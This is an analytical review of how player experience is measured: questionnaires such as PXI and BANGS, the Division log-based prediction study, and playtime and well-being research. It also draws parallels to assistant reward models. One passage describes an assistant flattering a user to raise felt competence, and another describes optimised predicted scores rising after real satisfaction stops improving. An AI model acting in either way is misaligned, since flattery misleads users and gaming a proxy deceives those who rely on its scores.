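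The Player Experience Inventory (PXI) is based on means-end theory, an idea from marketing research that people choose a product for what its features do for them, first in use and then at a more personal level. The PXI therefore has two layers, each with five scores. The functional layer covers ease of control, challenge, feedback on progress, clarity of goals and rules, and audiovisual appeal. The psychosocial layer covers mastery, autonomy, immersion, curiosity and meaning. Each score comes from three statements that players rate from −3 to +3.

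Versions of a game can score differently on one layer but not another. Hossan, Tasnim and Eishita (*Can You Keep Calm?*, 2025) built a version of the mobile game Flappy Bird that slowed down when the player's heart rate rose. Their 25 players rated the versions differently on control, challenge and goals, but not on any of the five psychosocial scores. Perhaps the slowing made the game easier to handle without making it matter more to anyone. It's also possible that a deeper difference didn't show because there were only 25 players, each playing for about a minute at a time.

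The PXI has done better than the GEQ in independent testing. Perrig, Scharowski and colleagues (2024), in *Independent validation of the Player Experience Inventory*, found problems with the immersion questions but otherwise largely supported it. In their data from 1,518 players, a model with ten separate scores fitted better than one with a single general "player experience" behind them all. For that reason, *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), a paper on AI agents that develop software over several days, did not add the scores into a total when it used the PXI to evaluate a game.

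A developer training a reward model couldn't refuse in the same way. They would have to decide how much weight to give mastery relative to ease of control, which can't be determined from any questionnaire.

### Why frustration is more than low satisfaction

PENS and the PXI both miss some of the ways a game can go wrong for a player. Two people might report no sense of connection to others in a game. One has been playing a solitary puzzle and never expected company. The other has teammates who mock her mistakes and then throw her off the team. Both would score low on relatedness, but only the second has had a bad experience.

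Psychologists call the second kind of experience need frustration. Frustrated autonomy feels like coercion, frustrated competence like failure and self-doubt, and frustrated relatedness like loneliness or exclusion. Satisfaction and frustration can occur together. A player may feel highly skilled during a match and coerced by a daily task that expires at midnight. If a questionnaire has only a single scale from low to high, she will probably mark somewhere in the middle.

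Frustration also seems to affect whether people keep playing. Ballou and Deterding (2023) found that players readily recalled frustrating episodes, and that these episodes changed their expectations of future play and, in turn, whether they continued.

The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS) has 18 statements, three for the satisfaction of each need and three for its frustration. Ballou and colleagues tested it in five studies with 1,246 people. They worded the relatedness statements so that a bond with a fictional character could count, whereas one of the PENS statements is specifically about other players. Ubisoft's questionnaire covers both kinds of bond but in separate statements, so a player who has only one kind gets a middling score. The results of the five BANGS studies supported the six-part structure, but the autonomy-frustration statements were less reliable, and satisfaction and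 frustration of relatedness were, surprisingly, uncorrelated.

The Center for Self-Determination Theory, which distributes questionnaires based on the theory, has since stopped recommending BANGS because later research showed that it lacked predictive validity. *All BANG, little buck* (2026) likewise reports that need-related experiences are only weakly linked with how people play.

This problem makes the questionnaires nearly useless for forecasting play. It's less clear how much it matters for finding out what players get from a game, because people with new babies stop playing games they love, and a questionnaire that predicted play perfectly would only duplicate the logs. Still, a scale has to predict something outside itself, and well-being is the obvious candidate. *The basic needs in games (BANG) model of video games* (2025) combined Xbox records with repeated surveys and found partial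 support for the theory's account of well-being.

A high need score also can't rule out compulsive use. The autonomy statements in PENS concern freedom inside the game, such as choosing what to do next, and someone who can't stop playing may still feel entirely free in that way. Ballou and colleagues cite a study in which high need satisfaction from games, combined with frustrated needs in daily life, was associated with poorly controlled play. That makes sense because a person who feels useless at work and brilliant in the game has a strong reason to keep playing. To tell this player from a contented one, a researcher would have to ask about the rest of the player's life and whether they had wanted to stop.

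### Long forms, awkward wording and unpleasant games

Studios also have practical objections. Long questionnaires tire people, and some recruitment platforms charge by the minute, so researchers have developed shorter versions. *Validation of the GUESS-18* describes how a questionnaire on satisfaction with games went from 55 statements to 18, and *The development and validation of the Immersion Experience Questionnaire Short Form (IEQ-SF)* reduces another from 31 to 11.

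A questionnaire can be cut too short. In *An Investigation of the Test-Retest Reliability of the miniPXI*, Haider, Wallner and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the PXI with one statement per score and concluded that single statements may be unsuitable for tracking the more complex parts of experience over time. A single question about overall enjoyment did give stable answers. That stability is useful, but it doesn't resolve Hopson's complaint, because a stable score can still be uninformative to a designer.

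Wording causes subtler problems. Questionnaires often include a few negative statements to catch people who agree with everything. In their study, Brühlmann and Schmid dropped the one negative statement in PENS, about *not* being emotionally affected by events in the game, because it fitted so badly with related statements. Some respondents had probably missed the "not". The time frame also matters, since a player can answer about the last session, one game over months, or gaming in general. Ballou (2024) provides a separately validated wording of BANGS for each. Careful testing can reduce such effects but won't remove them.

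People value some games without finding them pleasant. Players may prize a horror game for frightening them or a story about bereavement for making them cry. Need questionnaires handle these games better than fun scores do, because a high score doesn't require a pleasant experience. A player who beats a brutal opponent on the fortieth attempt can report high competence and a miserable evening, and the PXI's meaning score can capture some of the bereavement story's value. Frustration scores are harder to defend here. A game about nursing a dying parent might leave the player powerless on purpose. BANGS would accurately record frustrated autonomy and competence, but a designer who tried to reduce that frustration would ruin the game.

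### Two questions about one answer

The same approach carries over fairly naturally to assistants. Suppose the treasurer of a choir has a spreadsheet with members' names in column A, concerts in column B and payments in column C. She asks an assistant how to add up everything a member named Okafor has paid. The assistant gives her a formula, SUMIF(A:A,"Okafor",C:C), and tells her where to paste it. The formula works, and when she is asked "was this helpful?", she says yes.

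Now suppose the assistant had given the same formula and explained that its three parts are the column to search, the thing to look for and the column to add up. She would say yes to that as well, perhaps a little less enthusiastically because there was more to read. The question "Did this leave you more able to do it yourself?" distinguishes the two replies. When she wants the total for the spring concert a month later, the explanation lets her swap column A for column B and type in the concert's name. If she had only the formula, she would have to go back to the assistant, which would improve the product's retention figures.

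The second question isn't always better than the first. If she had wanted one number five minutes before a committee meeting, she could answer "no, and I didn't need to be" and be perfectly happy. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise how competent users feel would get one that lectures people who are in a hurry. It would make more sense to ask first whether she wanted to learn the method, which respects her autonomy, and to count the competence answer only if she did.

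She is also reporting a feeling. Fluent explanations and praise can both convince people that they've understood something they haven't. An assistant that told her she had a gift for spreadsheets might score well on felt competence while teaching her nothing, which would be a form of sycophancy. Watching whether she can work out the concert total on her own would be a much stronger test.

Questions about need frustration would separate complaints that a thumbs-down tends to lump together. A user might feel stupid after a condescending reply, or pushed around by an assistant that rewrote her whole spreadsheet when she had asked for one formula. Relatedness is the hardest of the three needs to carry over to AI. Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they were intrigued by how artificial intelligence might meet that need, but they measured it only between human players. If a user says she feels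 close to an assistant, her relatedness score goes up whether the assistant has eased her loneliness or replaced her friends.

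## The Division: predicting motivation from play logs

Questionnaires only cover the players who answer them, usually a few hundred out of millions. Massive Entertainment, a studio owned by Ubisoft, hoped to fill in the missing answers using logs of how people played its online shooter Tom Clancy's The Division. Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019), in *Your Gameplay Says It All*, trained a model on the survey answers of a few hundred players. The model then predicted from behaviour alone which of two players felt more competent, more autonomous or more connected to others.

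This is probably the game study most similar to reward modeling, which also uses a small set of human judgments to predict how people would judge new cases.

### The logs and the survey

Players of The Division play government agents in a ruined New York. They complete missions alone or in groups, rise through 30 levels and collect better equipment. In an area called the Dark Zone, they can also kill other players and take their rewards.

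The researchers started with 443 players and kept 298 after removing missing values, corrupted entries and outliers. They had to remove more than usual because the logging service had inflated some playtimes. They described each player with 30 features. Twenty-six were simple measures such as number of sessions, total playtime, playtime in groups, missions completed, level reached, and the season pass, which gives access to paid expansions. The other four recorded the player's style of play, such as "Adventurer" for people who mostly did missions alone.

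The survey was the Ubisoft Perceived Experience Questionnaire, which two of the researchers, Azadvar and Canossa, had introduced in *UPEQ* (2018). Players rate 24 statements from 1 to 5. Twenty-one cover the three needs of self-determination theory (competence, autonomy and relatedness), and three cover presence. Each player gets an average score for each need and for presence.

### From ratings to ordered pairs

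The researchers train the model only on which of two players gave the higher score, not on the scores themselves. They keep a pair only if the scores differ by more than 10% of the second player's score. Suppose Asha scores 4.2 for competence, Ben 3.0 and Chloe 2.9. Asha and Ben differ by 1.2, well above the 0.3 threshold, and Asha and Chloe differ by 1.3, so the researchers keep both pairs. They discard the pair of Ben and Chloe because the scores differ by only 0.1, which could easily be noise.

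They then subtract one player's features from the other's. If Asha completed 60 missions and spent 100 hours in groups, and Ben completed 45 missions and spent 30 hours in groups, Asha minus Ben is (15, 70). This example gets the label +1 because Asha's score is higher. The reverse, (−15, −70), gets the label −1. Asha and Chloe provide two more examples, so the three players produce four examples in total.

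A ranking support vector machine learns to tell the +1 examples from the −1 examples. In its linear version, it looks for a list of weights w, one for each feature, such that

w · (x_Asha − x_Ben) > 0

where x is a player's list of features. This is the same as requiring w · x_Asha to be greater than w · x_Ben, so the weights give every player a score. The machine prefers weights that leave a wide margin between the two kinds of example, and a setting called C determines how heavily it penalises mistakes. The researchers also tried a non-linear version, which allows the effect of one feature to depend on the others.

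A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula learns from differences in much the same way, although it turns each difference into a probability.

### Should ratings be read as rankings?

The researchers discarded the size of the differences because they doubted it meant much. *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), from the same University of Malta institute as three of them, explains why. If two people find a device equally easy to use, one may call it "very easy" and the other "extremely easy". The steps on a scale may also be unequal, since some people rarely use the extremes, but an average assumes they are equal.

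Another argument is psychological. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) argues that people judge an experience by comparing it with others they remember, and that their standard shifts as they have new experiences. The same rating can therefore mean different things at the start and end of a session. The paper cites studies in which people reported the intensity of an emotion either with a number or by saying which of two cases was stronger and by how much. Scales built from the comparisons had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for the numbers.

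Researchers have disagreed for nearly a century about whether ratings can be treated as numbers, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026). They largely agree that answers to a single question shouldn't be analysed this way, but they disagree about scales that combine several questions, such as Ubisoft's. The paper recommends ordinal regression, which estimates where the boundaries between answers lie instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. Even *Ratings are Overrated!* mentions a dataset in which treating ratings as numbers made little difference to the correlations.

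The Division study also follows the argument only in part, because it converts ratings into rankings. Yannakakis and colleagues consider this second best to asking people to compare things directly. The two methods can give different results. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tested whether crowd workers' direct comparisons differed from comparisons derived from ratings, and found stronger evidence of a difference on the more subjective tasks, such as judging taglines.

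A more serious problem is that every pair in the Division study compares two different people, which *Ratings are Overrated!* says researchers must avoid. If Asha gives fours more readily than Ben, the model will learn that she feels more competent, when she may just be more agreeable. Melhart and colleagues write that their method eliminates reporting biases, but it can't eliminate this one. They had only one set of answers from each player, so they couldn't compare a player with herself.

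The 10% rule still treats the ratings as numbers, so which pairs it drops depends on how the questionnaire numbers its answers. Suppose two players score 4.5 and 4.1, and 4.1 is the second score. The difference of 0.4 is just under 10% of 4.1, so the pair is dropped. If the answers had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same players would have scored 3.5 and 3.1, and the pair would have been kept.

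### How good is 80%?

To test the model, the researchers divided the players into ten groups of about 30. They trained on nine groups, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. They separated the groups before forming any pairs, so the model never saw a test player during training. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Features used | Linear model, average | Non-linear model, average | Best single group, by factor |
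|---|---|---|---|
| Four play styles | 57% | About the same | 65–73% |
| 26 game metrics | 74.3% | 79.3% | 91–94% |
| All 30 features | 75% | 79.9% | 92–94.5% |

The 92% to 94% figures in the paper's abstract, described there as "near certainty", come from the last column, which gives the results for whichever test group went best. With only 30 players in each of the ten groups, some groups will do much better than average by luck, so a studio applying the model to new players should expect accuracy closer to 80%. On the studio's website, Canossa's *How Data Science and Machine Learning can help create better games* gives the accuracy as "up to 97%", which is higher than any result in the paper.

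The dataset is also smaller than it looks. The model learned about competence from roughly 44,000 comparisons, but these came from about 268 people. Each pair appears in both directions, so there were only about 22,000 distinct pairs, and each player can appear in many of them. If one player misunderstands a question, the same error can affect as many as 267 pairs. Pairing players is a reasonable way to train a ranking model, but it doesn't make 268 people more representative of the millions who played.

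The researchers excluded near-ties from the test as well as the training, which made the task easier. For competence, the 10% rule removed about 38% of the possible pairs. If the model is right 80% of the time on the remaining pairs and guesses on the others, its accuracy over all pairs would be about 68%. It would probably do slightly better than guessing on the near-ties, so 70% is a fair estimate. If predicted and reported scores both follow a bell curve, 70% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6.

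A correlation of 0.6 would still be impressive, and surprising given that later research with the BANGS questionnaire found only weak links between players' needs and how they play. The obvious next step is to test the trained model on a new sample of players.

Timing also complicates the result. The logs cover 2016 to 2018, but players took the survey in 2018, so someone who played mostly in the first few months might have been recalling a game from two years earlier. Melhart and colleagues accept that the survey measured a general disposition towards the game. That makes the answers more like delayed ratings than ratings given during play. A single survey and two-year totals also can't show when or why a player's feelings changed.

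### Playtime on both sides

The Ubisoft questionnaire had been validated partly by its relationship with behaviour. The 2018 paper reported that the scores for competence, autonomy and relatedness each predicted how long people played, how much money they spent and whether they played in groups. The Division study predicts the scores from similar behaviour, including playtime, group playtime and the season pass, so some success was likely.

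This isn't completely circular, because the players still had to give the answers, but the model may have learned little more than that people who play a lot say favourable things about the game. Melhart and colleagues compared the 10 players with the highest predicted scores and the 10 with the lowest. The features that differed most related to general playtime, especially completing missions, fighting other players and playing in groups. They don't report how well playtime alone would have predicted the answers. That comparison would have been easy to run, as would a test using only pairs of players with similar hours.

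The wording of the questionnaire adds to the problem. Three of its six statements about competence, listed in *Measuring Players' Experience of Need Satisfaction in Digital Games* (Kayser, Perrig and Brühlmann, 2021), are about whether the player has improved with time or practice. Almost anyone who has played for 200 hours can agree with those, including people who feel hopeless at the game whenever they lose. A model could therefore predict much of the competence score from hours played without detecting whether anyone feels competent.

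Kayser and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 369 players of League of Legends and found that the statements didn't fall into the three intended groups. The relatedness group fared worst. Its statements mix liking one's teammates, paying attention to what other players do, and caring about fictional characters. The scores did explain 37% of the variation in enjoyment, mostly through autonomy and relatedness, so the questionnaire does measure something relevant. But when a model correctly predicts which of two players scores higher on such a mixture, it's hard to know what the model has learned.

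The survey might have helped identify compulsive players. Melhart and colleagues note that, in self-determination theory, motivation without autonomy is either compulsive or "introjected", meaning it comes from internal pressure such as guilt. A player with very long hours and a low autonomy score would therefore deserve a closer look. But the model tends to predict high autonomy for people who play a lot, so it would probably misclassify a compulsive player as acting freely.

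### What if a studio optimised the score?

Canossa writes that Ubisoft can now infer the motivation of "all the millions of players" and will use this to offer more personalised experiences. He doesn't propose redesigning the game to maximise the predicted scores. Still, a studio with automatically updated scores for every player will be tempted to treat an increase as an improvement.

Many of the players with the lowest predicted competence had reached level 30 unusually early, and Melhart and colleagues suggest that they were rushing through the game. A studio could raise predicted competence by making everyone level up more slowly. Fewer players would then reach level 30 early, but they might feel held back rather than more competent. Similarly, a studio could require a group for more missions. Group playtime would rise, and predicted relatedness probably would too, even if players resented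 having to find a team.

These changes could fail because the model learned from differences between people. Players who chose to play in groups felt more connected than those who didn't, perhaps because they already had friends in the game. Pushing a solitary player into a group might not make her feel the same. The training data don't include anyone who played two versions of the game.

Reward models for assistants have an advantage here because a rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt. The rater's generosity affects both answers equally, and the comparison is between answers, which the developer can change. But a reward model can also go wrong once an assistant starts producing answers unlike those people judged. In both cases, optimisation changes the relationship the model learned, and the predicted score can keep rising after people's opinions have stopped improving.

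A studio could check the prediction by giving the new version to a random half of its players and surveying some people from each half. If predicted competence goes up and reported competence doesn't, the studio should stop using the prediction for that decision. It would need a few hundred new answers each time, which is feasible for a game with millions of players. The same goes for a developer who predicts users' satisfaction from logs of their conversations with an assistant.

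### Predicting experience from video

Later studies have tried to predict how an experience changes from moment to moment. In *Predicting Player Engagement in Tom Clancy's The Division 2*, Pinitas, Barthet and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people to play the sequel's first mission for about an hour. The players then watched a recording of their play at double speed and turned a mouse wheel to show how engaged they had been. The researchers divided the 20 usable sessions into overlapping ten-second windows and labelled engagement in each window as high or low relative to that player's average. This avoids the main problem with the pairs in the earlier study, because a generous rater's scores are compared only with that rater's other scores.

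A neural network given only the controller inputs was right 52% of the time, barely above the 51% it could get by always choosing the more common label. Video alone gave 59.4%, and the two together gave 64.5%. When the researchers also included which 20-minute part of the session a window came from, accuracy with both video and controller inputs rose to 72% on average.

But the controller-only network also reached 72% once it was given the time. Since controller inputs had been almost useless before, much of the improvement may reflect how engagement tends to rise or fall over a mission that everyone played from beginning to end. A network given only the time would have shown whether this was the case, but Pinitas and colleagues don't report one.

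They also defined high engagement as tension, excitement and readiness, and acknowledged that it can come from terror or anger as well as happiness. Like skin conductance, high engagement doesn't show whether players are enjoying themselves.

### Asking language models instead

Language models may remove the need for training data. Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, showed several models pairs of frames from 20 shooting games and asked whether engagement was rising or falling. The correct answers came from five people who had watched the footage, so the study tested how well models predict viewers' engagement, not players'. The best approach, GPT-4o with a few examples, averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Results varied widely between games, and another model reached 0.89 in some. The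 researchers again left out the moments when engagement hardly changed.

The task doesn't seem to have become easy since GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2026 test of three models on nine shooter games. Without examples, the models often did no better than always giving the most common answer for that game. Retrieving relevant examples helped the models judge a single moment in some settings, but they still struggled to predict whether engagement had changed.

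Models can also judge a whole game. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked people and models how fun various games would be, and let them define fun for themselves. Models that answered immediately matched people's judgments poorly, while those that reasoned first did better. People sometimes split into two camps over the same game, which an average would hide. *MeepleLM* (2026) is meant to preserve such disagreements by using a board game's rules to predict how different types of player would experience it. The types are based on a large collection of players' reviews.

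Some developers now use predicted player experience to improve or score games. In *PREFER* (2026), language models rate recorded play on dimensions adapted from questionnaires such as the PXI, and the preferences of invented players guide changes to the rules. *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems turn films into games, has three AI models play each game and fill in a 24-item questionnaire. It converts their average rating, r, into a score of 25 × (r − 1), so a rating of 4 becomes 75 out of 100. A developer who tuned a system to raise this score would be making games that AI models rate highly, and would still need to test whether people enjoyed them more.

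Checking such predictions is difficult even when people are involved. Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) point out in *Beyond Asking* that researchers often infer traits from behaviour because they distrust players' self-reports, but then use self-reports to check the results. Lu and colleagues avoided this by building artificial players for a shooting game and setting four of their traits in advance, including how keen each player was to collect items, so they knew the right answers.

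The language model GPT-5.6 Sol read records of these players' games, and its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the true settings. A conventional statistical model trained on labelled sessions reached 0.77. The language model's correlation was only 0.43 for keenness to collect, because items appeared only when a player killed enemies. Players who rarely fought had little to collect, however keen they were. On a level with plenty of items, the correlation rose to 0.92. The features in the original Division study have the same weakness, since someone with little group playtime may dislike playing with others or may just have no friends who are free at the same times.

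Lu and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people. Each person played one level that a system had adapted to their recorded behaviour and another adapted to their questionnaire answers. Every participant scored higher on the behaviour-based level than on the standard level they had played first, whereas scores on the questionnaire-based level went up for some and down for others. But the scores were the language model's estimates of each player's ability, so the pilot doesn't show which level people enjoyed more.

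## Playtime and well-being: survey answers matched to company logs

The Division researchers used play logs to predict what players thought of a game. A group at the Oxford Internet Institute has instead matched logs to surveys to find out whether people who play more feel better or worse in general. If they did, a studio could use data it already has to estimate how much good or harm its game does. Most earlier studies relied on players' own estimates of their hours, which are inaccurate, so the Oxford group persuaded companies to share their records.

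### Two games and one survey

For *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski worked with Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America, which emailed survey invitations to adult players of two games. Electronic Arts invited 250,000 players of Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville, a cartoonish shooter, and 518 finished the survey, a response rate of 0.21%. Nintendo sent 342,825 invitations to players of Animal Crossing: New Horizons, a gentle game about life on an island, and got 6,011 responses, or 1.75%. The researchers could match 471 of the Electronic Arts respondents and 2,756 of the Nintendo respondents to company logs.

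The survey asked people how often they had experienced six pleasant and six unpleasant feelings in the past two weeks, each rated from 1 to 7. Their score was the average for the pleasant feelings minus the average for the unpleasant ones, so it could range from −6 to +6. Players also filled in PENS, the need-satisfaction questionnaire, with added questions about enjoyment and extrinsic motivation, such as feeling pressured to play. The companies supplied logs of the sessions each person had played in the same two weeks.

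Players who had played for longer felt slightly better. Playing ten more hours over the two weeks was associated with well-being 0.10 standard deviations higher among Plants vs. Zombies players and 0.06 higher among Animal Crossing players. Playtime explained about 1% of the differences in well-being. Some health researchers think people need a change of about half a standard deviation to feel an improvement. To reach that threshold, an Animal Crossing player would have to play about 80 extra hours in two weeks, or nearly six extra hours a day. With a less demanding threshold, it would take about three and a half extra hours a day.

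Players' experience of the game was more closely related to their well-being than how long they played. A model that included needs and motivations as well as hours explained 29% of the differences in well-being for Plants vs. Zombies and 15% for Animal Crossing. In both games, players who felt more autonomy and relatedness reported higher well-being, and those with more extrinsic motivation reported lower well-being. Johannes and colleagues had expected extra hours to do more good for people who played willingly, but they found no sign of this, and needs and motivations were related to well-being however long people played.

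As in the original PENS studies, these percentages are probably too high, because both sets of ratings came from the same person in one sitting. One of the extrinsic statements was about playing to escape, and an unhappy person may agree with that regardless of how the game affects them. A single survey also can't show what causes what. People who already feel well may be more inclined to play, and a good income can pay for both a console and better health.

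### Seven games over six weeks

*Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same people repeatedly to help determine whether play affects well-being or the reverse. The researchers recruited players through seven publishers, whose games included Animal Crossing, the shooter Apex Legends and the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The publishers sent about 5.2 million invitations, and 108,880 people agreed to take part. The researchers kept the 38,935 who had answered a well-being question and had played during the study. These players received three surveys, two weeks apart, and the publishers supplied logs of their play for the two weeks before each one.

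With repeated surveys, researchers can compare a person with herself. The statistical model estimates each player's usual playtime and usual well-being, and then works only with departures from those. If p is how far someone's daily playtime is above her usual level, and w is how far her well-being is above its usual level, the model fits two equations at once:

w(now) = a × w(two weeks ago) + b × p(two weeks ago) + chance

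p(now) = c × p(two weeks ago) + d × w(two weeks ago) + chance

The coefficient b measures whether playing more than usual is followed by feeling better than usual, and d measures whether feeling better is followed by more play. The terms a and c account for the tendency of well-being and playtime, respectively, to carry over from one two-week period to the next. Stable differences between people, such as personality, don't affect these estimates because each person is compared with her own baseline.

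The researchers ran the model separately for each game and then combined the results. They also ran it with motivation in place of playtime. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Change in one two-week period | Feelings in the next (13-point scale) | Life satisfaction in the next (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One more hour of play a day | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| One point more intrinsic motivation | +0.10 (−0.01 to 0.18) | +0.18 (0.08 to 0.32) |
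| One point more extrinsic motivation | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.04) | −0.11 (−0.28 to 0.05) |

Playtime had no clear effect on either measure, and well-being had practically no effect on later playtime. People who generally played more weren't noticeably happier, so the small correlation from 2021 didn't reappear.

Motivation predicted well-being better than hours played, though only one of its four intervals excludes zero. A one-point change in motivation is also large, since the average player's intrinsic motivation moved by only 0.36 points over the whole study. And the model can't rule out other causes that change from week to week. Vuorre and colleagues give the example of free time, which could increase someone's play now and improve their well-being later, hiding any harm from the play.

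### Where the ten hours come from

The paper claims that an average player would have to play about ten more hours a day to notice any difference in how they felt. Based on earlier research, it puts the smallest change in mood that people can perceive at 2% of the scale, or 0.26 points on a 13-point scale. An extra daily hour of play adds about 0.03 points, so a noticeable change would take 8.7 hours. With the less rounded effect of about 0.027 points, it would take just under ten.

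This figure is much less certain than it sounds. If the true effect were at the top of its interval, 0.16, people would notice an improvement with an extra 1.6 hours of play a day. If it were at the bottom, −0.09, about three extra hours would make them feel noticeably worse. The threshold for a noticeable change is also doubtful. The paper describes it as 0.20 points on a five-point scale, but that is 5% of the distance from 1 to 5, and a 5% threshold would more than double the hours needed.

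The data better support the more modest claim that ordinary changes in playtime probably make no difference the average player would notice two weeks later. The average player's daily playtime varied by only about half an hour during the study. Even at the top of the interval, an extra half hour would add just 0.08 points, well below either threshold. The study did not test the effect of ten extra hours a day.

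### Questions inside PowerWash Simulator

Surveys two weeks apart will miss effects that fade by the next morning. To study shorter periods, the Oxford group worked with the studio FuturLab on a research edition of PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning with a pressure washer. Anyone who owned the game could switch to this edition, which logged what they cleaned and when, and showed them questions as they played. *An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting data, which cover 11,080 players in 39 countries over 222 days.

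Characters called "The Researchers" warned the player that a question was coming. The game then froze the controls and showed one of six questions at random, on mood, enjoyment, focus, autonomy, competence or immersion. The mood question was "How are you feeling right now?", and players moved a slider between "Very bad" and "Very good" or pressed "Skip". Questions appeared at most six times an hour and at least five minutes apart, whereas the Halo 2 study interrupted players every three minutes. Players unlocked a cosmetic item for every 12 answers, up to five items.

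At each login, players had a one in ten chance of getting a question about their mood before play began, which gives a baseline. Their answers went straight to the researchers and FuturLab couldn't see them, so players had less reason to be polite.

Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, analysed 162,325 mood ratings from 8,695 of these players. On a scale from 0 to 1, average mood was 0.749 before play and 0.783 during it, a rise of 0.034. In a second model, which followed mood through the session, the estimated rise was 0.068 after 15 minutes, with little change over the next few hours.

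Vuorre and colleagues predict that 72.1% of similar players get some lift in mood. They assume that players' individual changes follow a bell curve with an average of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.058, which puts that share of players above zero. The same curve puts roughly 18% below −0.02, a noticeable drop in mood by the 2% threshold. Mood can therefore improve on average even if a sizeable minority of players feel worse while playing.

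We can't tell how much of the lift in mood comes from the game. The study had no control group, and people might cheer up just as much if they sat down with a book after work. Players who aren't enjoying a session can quit before the next question, which leaves the happier ones to answer. The lift was largest for people who started in a low mood, but unusually low ratings tend to rise anyway. The players had also chosen to install a special edition of a game they already owned, so they probably liked it more than most players do.

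The prompts come closer to measuring liking than any two-week survey, but they provide much less information about wanting. They also stopped when players closed the game, so we don't know how long the lift lasts.

### Following players from one game to another

All three studies had logs from only one game per player, so someone who swaps an hour of Gran Turismo for an hour of another game appears to be playing less. Later studies have tried to record more of what each person plays.

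*Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime* (Ballou, Sewall and colleagues, 2023) followed Xbox players for three months and found no practically significant effect of playtime on well-being or of well-being on playtime. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) studied 703 American adults who played on the Nintendo Switch and were recruited through a survey panel instead of a company's mailing list. It compared well-being with playtime over 12 periods, from the last hour to the last year, and found no clear link in any of them.

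The researchers decided beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, because failing to find a link doesn't show that there isn't one. People notice a change of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and American adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so an effect below 0.06 points per daily hour would be too small to notice even if someone spent all their free time playing. For general well-being over two weeks, the estimate was 0.08, with a 99% interval from −0.02 to 0.18. The test was inconclusive because that interval includes both zero and effects three times the limit. One reason is that just over half the participants hadn't played any Nintendo-published game in the previous two weeks.

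Ballou and colleagues also asked whether gaming helped or interfered with five parts of people's lives, such as work, social life and daily routines, and called the average answer "life fit". A one-point difference in life fit, on a seven-point scale, typically went with a 0.24-point difference in well-being, however much people played. The measure is new and nobody has validated it. Low well-being could also affect the life-fit answers, since people who feel low may blame their gaming.

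In *Open Play*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues describe the largest effort so far, a public dataset built from Steam, Xbox, Nintendo and phone records. They screened 34,922 people in Britain and the United States to find 2,544 who qualified, and 1,978 of those completed at least one survey. The surveys ran for 12 weeks, and the logs cover 1.5 million hours of play. Microsoft and Nintendo supplied their own records. For Steam, the researchers wrote a web app that recorded play with players' permission, and phone users sent screenshots of their screen-time reports.

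Two studies have used these data to look beyond total hours. *All BANG, little buck* followed 555 American players with daily surveys for a month. On days when games had met their psychological needs better than usual, their needs in life as a whole were also better met. But neither this nor having a frustrating day made a detectable difference to whether they played in the next 24 hours.

The same paper returned to PowerWash Simulator and found a similar result. A player whose need satisfaction rose from 1 to 10 on a ten-point scale would be expected to play only 5.9 minutes longer, and the interval (−1.4 to 14.2 minutes) includes zero. The next session would be expected to start about 3.7 hours sooner. Hours played are therefore a poor measure of how satisfying people found the game. The paper suggests that habit, cues and recent rewards might explain short-term play better, which would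 fit the idea that return visits reflect wanting more than they reflect liking.

When people play may matter more than how much they play. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) used the Open Play data to study play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each extra ten minutes of late play a day was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of reporting poor sleep quality. Late players didn't sleep noticeably less, feel sleepier during the day or report lower well-being, and the tests for these outcomes were precise enough to rule out all but small effects. The sleep quality result doesn't show that late play causes poor sleep, since some people play late because they can't sleep.

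### Who is missing from the averages

Low response rates are a problem only if the people who reply differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result. There is good reason to think they did in the seven-game study. Fewer than one in three people who answered the first survey also answered the third, and those who dropped out were younger, less satisfied with their lives and more extrinsically motivated. The estimated effect of play was so close to zero that its sign depended on what Vuorre and colleagues assumed about the missing people. Assuming that they felt worse than the model predicted made the estimate positive, and assuming that they felt better made it negative.

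Many people who had quit were also missing. Publishers invited only those who had played within the past two weeks to two months, depending on the game. The researchers then dropped the 58% of people answering a well-being question who hadn't played during the study. Someone who gave up Apex Legends in the spring because it was making her miserable wouldn't appear in the summer's data. Leaving her out makes the game look better for people than it was, although the study also left out people who were happy when they stopped playing.

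Averages can hide harm even when no players are missing from the data. Suppose an extra hour a day raises well-being by 0.05 points for 95% of players and lowers it by 0.4 points for the other 5%. The average effect is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.03 points, which is what the seven-game study found. But the 5% would feel noticeably worse with just one extra hour a day. The study also excluded sessions of more than ten hours because many are logging errors. Some may have been real, and the people who played them would be among the most interesting to study.

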